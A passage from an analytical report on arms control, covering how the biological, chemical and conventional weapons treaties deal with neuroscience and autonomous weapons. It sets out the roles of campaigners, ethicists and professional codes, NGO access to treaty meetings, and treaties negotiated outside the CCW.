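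The overlap with the CWC would have been another difficulty. Bioregulators are toxic chemicals as well as possible toxins, so the committee would have needed to work with the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. In February 2026 delegates could not agree whether the text should name the organisations the mechanism may consult. Without regular contact, each set of scientists might have assumed that the other was dealing with neuroscience, as Perry Robinson thought had happened with toxins.

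Most devices that act on the brain would have been outside the committee's remit. A good committee might have said so, and governments would then at least have known to look elsewhere for rules on them.

Even a clear report would not have decided whether a harmful dose of a bioregulator is a toxin, because that depends on the meaning of the treaty, which members would have had to agree on by consensus. CWC members could vote, and they still took years to act on warnings from the OPCW's scientists about incapacitating chemicals. But under the proposed design, governments would already have had a report on neuroscience, including any disagreements among the experts, when the 2016 conference broke down over its future work programme.

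## What ethicists and civil society can do

While BTWC members kept putting off neuroscience from one meeting to the next, academics and campaigners outside government kept writing about it. They have no vote under any of the three treaties, and governments can ignore them. But they can choose their own subjects and publish without anyone's consent, and some have worked on one problem for decades.

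### Putting a weapon on the agenda

The CCW took up autonomous weapons unusually quickly. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012. A coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) launched the Stop Killer Robots campaign in April 2013, and a month later Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked governments to pause development. By November 2013, CCW members had agreed to discuss the subject. The campaigners had help from within the CCW, as the French ambassador who chaired it that year proposed the mandate. Still, members would probably not have acted so soon without outside pressure.

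Much of the campaign's work since then has been counting the states that support a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that have at some point supported a binding instrument. The campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 98 midway through the November conference, although 163 states had voted in October for a call to negotiate. A government can vote for a resolution in New York without doing much for a treaty in Geneva, so the most useful figure was a smaller one from August, when the campaign counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate on the experts' draft, one more than Article 8 requires for a conference on a new protocol.

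The Geneva Conventions give the ICRC a role that the campaigners don't have. In May 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. The elements that the CCW's experts adopted in September 2026 also combine bans with restrictions, an approach several European governments had promoted, but they leave out the ban on weapons that target people. After the November conference, the ICRC repeated its call for both bans and told governments that they "must find a way" to deliver what the 163 states had asked for, Anews reports.

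Outsiders had considerable influence over what the CCW discussed and some over the shape of the text. They had much less influence over its toughest provisions, which the governments developing these weapons were willing to block.

### Photographs from a police fair

In May 2006 the Omega Research Foundation, a British organisation that studies the trade in police and military equipment, photographed a poster for a "narcosis gun" called the BBQ-901 at a police fair in Beijing. The photograph appears in *Report shines spotlight on incapacitating chemical agent weapons*, the University of Bradford's announcement of a 2014 study by Crowley and Dando. Companies advertise their products at these fairs, so visitors can learn about weapons that a government might not declare.

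*Down the Slippery Slope* (Crowley and Dando, 2014) used published sources to survey research that could help someone develop incapacitating weapons. Crowley presented the study to CWC members that year while copies were handed out in the hall (Crowley, *Statement to the 19th Conference of States Parties*). Intersec's *Chemical warfare* later reported the findings to readers in the security trade.

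Bradford and Omega have used the same method on devices that spread riot control agents. Crowley wrote a report on wide-area devices in 2013 and another on remotely operated ones in 2015. A 2018 statement published by the OPCW drew on both to warn CWC members about inadequate regulation. In a 2021 statement on the OPCW's website, campaigners cited documented cases from 2018 in which security forces in a Middle Eastern country used commercial drones to drop tear gas on crowds, sometimes hitting bystanders, journalists and field medical facilities.

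The effect on the treaty is harder to establish. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board came to share the concern, and Crowley quoted the board's warning about refillable devices in a 2020 statement that the OPCW published. The board may have reached that view independently of Bradford. CWC members have still not set up the review of devices that Crowley keeps asking for.

Crowley and Dando had also campaigned for years on CNS-acting chemicals, and in that case the members did act, in 2021, after three governments had taken up the cause. Good evidence seems to need a government willing to sponsor it if it is to lead to action. The evidence also has limits. A sales poster proves that somebody offered a product, but not that anyone bought it or that it works, and evidence gathered at fairs misses secret programmes.

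### Reports from closed meetings

Anyone can watch the formal sessions of the BTWC working group online, but few people have the time, and much of the bargaining takes place elsewhere. Since 2006 Richard Guthrie of CBW Events has written daily reports on the treaty's meetings for the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of NGOs. In August 2026 the working group spent most of three days in small private groups, with up to five meeting at once. Some delegations had only one person available and told Guthrie they could not follow everything. Each morning, they and everyone else could read in his report what each group had brought back to the main hall.

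Guthrie keeps his own opinions in a separate passage at the end of a session. He depends on what delegates choose to tell him about the private talks, so his reports are strongest on what was said in public. Still, they are the only continuous account most outsiders will read of how the members' positions have changed.

Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, does similar work on the CCW and is more openly partisan. It names the governments that support or oppose a proposal, which makes it harder for a delegation to take one position in Geneva and another at home.

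Monitoring also lets observers find weak points in a draft. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online consultation that the chair of the autonomous weapons talks held in January 2026 for states outside the treaty, international organisations and NGOs. Some participants objected to a paragraph that would have let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and for work on countermeasures. The chair said the paragraph was based on the treaty banning cluster munitions. One participant replied that the draft included that treaty's exception but left out the duty to report on its use. Others wanted wording on predictability and reliability put back. That wording was in the text by September but was removed again on the last day of the talks.

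### Codes and pledges

Some weapons cannot be made without the expertise of particular professions. Developing an incapacitating gas requires people who understand anaesthetic doses, and in 2007 the British Medical Association, which represents the country's doctors, told its members not to supply that knowledge. Its report, *The Use of Drugs as Weapons*, concluded that no drug could incapacitate people in a tactical situation without a risk of death, and that none was likely to in the foreseeable future. The Royal Society reached much the same conclusion in 2012. Nobody can say how much difference the doctors made, and a government that wants such a weapon can look for a pharmacologist who is willing to help.

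*The Governance of Dual-Use Neuroscience* (Dando, 2015) mentions a pledge that the neuroscientist Curtis Bell drafted for individual neuroscientists to sign. Signatories promise to learn how others might use their field to violate human rights or international law, and to refuse to take part knowingly. Limiting the promise to knowing participation is fair to scientists, but it leaves out most of the problem. The researchers who discovered what orexin does could have signed honestly, and their papers would be just as useful to someone designing a weapon. Such a pledge can only deprive a weapons programme of staff who would need to know what they were working on.

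Chemists and biologists have preferred guidelines that institutions can use to write their own codes. In 2015, chemists from more than twenty countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines with the OPCW's support. Under these guidelines, chemists should use their science to benefit people and the environment, and take responsibility for preventing misuse. A year later, scientists convened by the American Chemical Society used the guidelines as a basis for a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics.

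The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines followed in 2021. Tianjin University in China, Johns Hopkins University in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership developed them with scientists from about twenty countries. Their ten principles cover subjects including training, research management and the care scientists should take over what they publish. It was an achievement for Chinese and American institutions to agree on them, given the strained relations between their governments.

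Governments have found it harder to agree on the guidelines. CBW Events reports that in August 2026 the United States proposed deleting a reference to them from the BTWC working group's draft. Iran wanted the group to "take note" of them. China replied that an earlier version had used "endorse", and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Laboratories can adopt the guidelines whatever governments decide, but a reference in an agreed text would give a university in a sceptical country some reason to do so. It would also bring China some prestige, which may be part of the American objection.

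None of these codes carries a penalty for violations. They become binding when someone with power over scientists, such as an employer, journal or funder, requires compliance.

### Teaching scientists the law

A chapter on neuroweapons in a 2014 American book on neurotechnology and national security details how armies might use drugs, microbes and toxins that act on the brain. According to Dando, the chapter discusses neither the CWC nor the BTWC, and the book's index does not list them. The Indian defence scientists who thought the BTWC allowed bioweapons for self-defence made a worse mistake of the same kind, and an hour's teaching might have prevented both.

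Dando has spent much of his career trying to educate biologists about the misuse of their science. From the mid-2000s, he and the sociologist Brian Rappert ran seminars for working biologists in more than a dozen countries. They found that most participants had given little thought to how others might misuse their research and knew little about the BTWC. Colleagues at Bradford used the lessons from these seminars to produce teaching material. In 2015, Dando still judged that awareness and education were "largely unachieved objectives", a decade after an influential American committee had called for them.

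Scientists seem more likely to attend training when it is compulsory than when they are only invited. Under a policy of September 2014, the US government required research institutions that it funded to train anyone working with any of fifteen listed agents and toxins, and to keep records of the training. Some institutions without federal money for such work also had to comply. But the list covered only dangerous germs and toxins, so a neuroscientist studying bioregulators might never have to attend. Good attendance also shows only that scientists have heard of the law. It would be very hard to show that the training has stopped anyone from joining a weapons programme, and Dando himself doubts that education can match the scale of the problem.

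### The case against machines that decide to kill

Ethicists have concentrated on autonomous weapons, and two of their arguments matter most for a treaty.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the argument from responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers did not choose to bomb them, and may have warned that the machine could make such choices. The commander sent the aircraft but did not pick the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible, and that using the weapon is therefore wrong, because a just war requires that somebody answer for each death.

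The usual reply is that the commander took a risk, and that people are responsible for the results of reckless risks even when they did not intend them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller developed this reply in 2016 by comparing weapons with bridges. Society decides how often a bridge may fail, and a builder who ignores that standard is to blame if the bridge fails because of it. If a bridge fails despite meeting the standard, perhaps nobody is to blame, but it is still not wrong to build bridges. This is a good answer as long as a standard exists and somebody has tested the weapon against it, but neither is true of most autonomous weapons today. Sparrow's argument therefore supports strict rules on testing and on who must approve a launch more than a complete ban.

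The argument from dignity would justify a ban on weapons that select and kill people without a human decision. Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that a machine cannot understand what it means to end a life, so a person it selects and kills has been treated as an object to be processed. On this argument, a human should make the decision even when the target is a soldier who may lawfully be killed.

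Critics of the argument from dignity, among them the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, point out that a gunner firing at a distant trench doesn't consider the individuals in it either. If the gunner's attack is compatible with dignity, it is unclear why a machine's is not. The roboticist Ronald Arkin adds that machines feel no fear or desire for revenge and might one day commit fewer crimes than soldiers do. If so, following the argument from dignity would expose civilians to a higher risk of death so that a human makes the decision to kill, and few civilians would agree to that.

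Arkin's assumption has not yet come true on a battlefield, so his reply justifies keeping an open mind but not deploying anything now. The comparison with the gunner is a stronger objection to Heyns's argument from dignity. A defender of Heyns can say that the gunner at least chose that trench for a reason, whereas nobody chose the man whom a drone finds an hour after launch. That distinction applies equally to the crew of a tank that the drone finds, so the argument, taken strictly, would prohibit such attacks on tanks as well as on people in the open. The ICRC does not go so far. Its line between people and military objects is easier to defend on the practical ground that software recognises a tank more reliably than it recognises a surrender.

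Ethical arguments have had more success in speeches than in draft texts. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned in November 2026 of "crossing a moral red line", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Two years earlier, the African and Arab groups, Brazil, Mexico and others had asked the CCW to consider more than the laws of war, including ethics. The experts' text mentioned ethics until the last day of the September talks, when the reference was removed.

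### Brain research and the trouble with "dual use"

Most codes and funding rules call on scientists to watch for dual use. *The Limits of Dual Use*, a 2018 article by a group of social scientists in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the term sorts research too crudely. The term divides uses into civilian and military, and much of what worries the group is neither. The article recommends that regulators look for specific harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and military affairs.

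Their political example is an experiment in which researchers passed a weak current through the front of volunteers' heads and reported that it reduced their bias against outsiders. A government that could reduce prejudice this way might also want to change how people feel about a minority or a protest. Their intelligence example is the use of brain scans as lie detectors, which nobody has shown to be reliable outside the laboratory.

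The critique is strongest on funding rules. The Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, required its scientists to work exclusively on civil applications. Such a rule does not stop others from later putting a benign result to hostile use. It may not exclude police work either, since the police are civilians, and the CWC is most open to dispute over chemicals for policing and interrogation. However, the four headings do not determine which uses are wrong. A regulator would still have to decide that, whereas the treaties' test of purpose, despite its difficulties, at least gives an answer when the purpose is known.

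In *When neuroscience leads to neuroweapons* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), the ethicists Nicholas Evans and Jonathan Moreno question the case for incapacitating weapons. They concede that a gas that harmlessly put everyone to sleep would be attractive in a hostage crisis, but say it is as unreal as a flying pig and so cannot guide action. They also argue that calling a weapon non-lethal ignores where people are when it takes effect, since a gentle shove that is harmless on a pavement can be fatal at the edge of a cliff. They add that a plant making incapacitating agents may be identical to one making lethal agents if only the dose differs, so tolerating the first would make the second harder to detect.

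Evans and Moreno wanted BTWC members to disclose their neuroscience programmes and to review the field in detail. They thought openness "should not be difficult to achieve". The review conference the following month adopted neither proposal, but it could hardly agree on anything, so this is only weak evidence against them.

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has gone furthest towards a common standard. In November 2025 its members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, under which governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought and treat brain data as sensitive. It is not binding and offers little direct guidance on military use, but its emphasis on consent would be a useful starting point for a defence ministry. An employee can in principle refuse to wear a headset that monitors attention, but a soldier under orders may not be able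 to, and an implant is much harder to remove than a headset.

### Who may enter the room

NGOs can take part in treaty meetings only with permission from the states they want to criticise. The OPCW's *Attendance and Participation by Non-Governmental Organisations at the Twenty-Sixth Session* (2021) quotes Rule 33 of the CWC conference's rules of procedure, which says that NGO representatives "may attend the plenary sessions". They must first apply to the OPCW, whose staff compile the applications for a General Committee of member states to decide on, according to the OPCW's *Conference of the States Parties*.

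The committee need not explain a refusal. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR, 2023), which documents abuses in Syria, says that in 2023 the committee rejected it for the third time. The CWC Coalition (2023) complained that rejected groups seemed to meet the published criteria, and asked for written reasons. Without these, an applicant cannot correct a fault or show that there was none. Fifty-two states later condemned "a small minority" of members for blocking groups that included the White Helmets, Syrian rescue workers who had treated victims of chemical attacks. Organisations with first-hand knowledge of a chemical attack are among those most likely to be kept out, because their evidence implicates a government.

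Many more civil society groups can't afford to take part. The Society for the Study of Peace and Conflict (2024), an Indian research group, told CWC members that the cost of travelling to The Hague leaves some regions badly represented. Sharma (2025) reports on an OPCW survey answered by fifty civil society groups, of which 40% were in Western Europe, 36% in Asia and 24% in Africa, so none were in Latin America or Eastern Europe. Holding meetings between the annual conferences, some of them online, would help at little cost. *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025) calls for NGOs to be included in the OPCW's work on AI, including future training and any follow-up to its working group. It also asks for funding, but campaigners who accept money from the OPCW may find it harder to criticise the organisation.

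CCW members disagree over the terms on which civil society observers may speak. Russia's objections to observers forced the whole annual meeting of November 2023 into informal mode (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*). A year later, Russia proposed that each organisation could speak once, informally, after states had finished all substantive discussion, and without being political (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Austria replied that any delegation can already raise a point of order if a speaker goes too far. The members could not agree and met informally again. In November 2026, Russia again wanted observers to wait until the end, and no other state supported it, IBTimes UK reports.

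Speaking last is a disadvantage because delegations have usually settled their positions by then. Informal sessions can be worse, since the chair may close them. Antena 3 reported that on the final day of the 2026 conference, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president because several states outside the treaty had been excluded from the talks. If a government the size of Egypt's can be excluded, an NGO is unlikely to be allowed to stay.

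Full access would not stop a single state from blocking consensus, as Russia could at that conference. Most governments there already wanted binding rules, so persuading a few more would have made no difference.

### Exaggeration and advertising

Campaigners have an incentive to make weapons sound nearer and worse than they are. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down students. Paul Scharre, who had worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, objected to the film's assumptions that governments would mass-produce such drones, terrorists would get them and nobody would have a defence. In November 2026 the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that killer robots "are already here". Experts cited by IBTimes UK said there was no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons were in use.

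This disagreement is partly about words. The CCW experts judge a weapon by what it is capable of, and by that standard some autonomous weapons have been on battlefields for years. But most people who hear "killer robot" imagine a machine that has chosen a victim and killed him, and there is little public evidence that this has happened. Campaigners who confuse the two meanings make it easy for opponents to dismiss the rest of their case.

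Waiting for proof also has risks. The Red Cross and Sweden were right to warn about blinding lasers years before most diplomats took the danger seriously. Speculation is defensible if the speaker says it is speculation, as Crowley and Dando generally do when they list research that someone could misuse and add that they have found no weapon.

The risk of advertising a weapon is more serious for chemical and biological agents. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later recovered from a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. He was responding to claims about ease, and a report can explain what the law prohibits without making such claims. Omega's photographs show only what the manufacturer was already trying to sell. A study of AI-designed toxins needs more care because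 fewer people know what is possible, and Urbina and his colleagues were right to withhold their list of molecules.

### Treaties made elsewhere

If one state blocks agreement in the CCW, the others can negotiate a treaty elsewhere without it. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a ban. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of NGOs, lobbied governments and took part in the talks, where states could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban.

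Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW failed to agree on a mandate to ban them. Talks began in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin fifteen months later. Governments had to endorse the aim before they could negotiate, which kept out those that would have come only to obstruct. The CCW adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003, contrary to Antena 3's report that it has produced no new weapons law in thirty years. But two bans in that period came from outside the CCW.

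Another approach is to negotiate with the major powers until the end. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the finished text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within a week, with only those three voting against. The CCW's experts could produce a text by 2028, which supporters could also take to the General Assembly if consensus fails. However, Russia and the United States know this history and may keep the draft weak for that reason.

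Treaties of this kind have had some effect on states that refuse to join. Textron, the last American company making cluster bombs, stopped in 2016 as orders fell and the weapons became unpopular. But the United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions from its stocks in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Members can also leave, as Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have done with the mine ban, citing the threat from Russia.

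An autonomous weapons treaty would start with similar countries missing. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the October 2026 resolution, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained, according to The Straits Times. Stop Killer Robots argues that starting negotiations matters more than which forum hosts them, and that willing states should go ahead if others will not join. A government would need to host the process and pay for much of it, as Canada and Norway did. Austria and Mexico, which helped propose a one-year negotiation at the CCW, are plausible candidates.

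Checking compliance would be harder than it is for mines. The mine ban has no permanent inspection body, and since 1999 the landmine campaign's researchers have done much of the checking, publishing a yearly report on each country. They can do this because mines leave craters and casualties, whereas a drone's wreckage does not show who or what chose the target. Researchers could go to arms fairs, as Omega does, and record what manufacturers say their drones can do, but they would not see later software updates.
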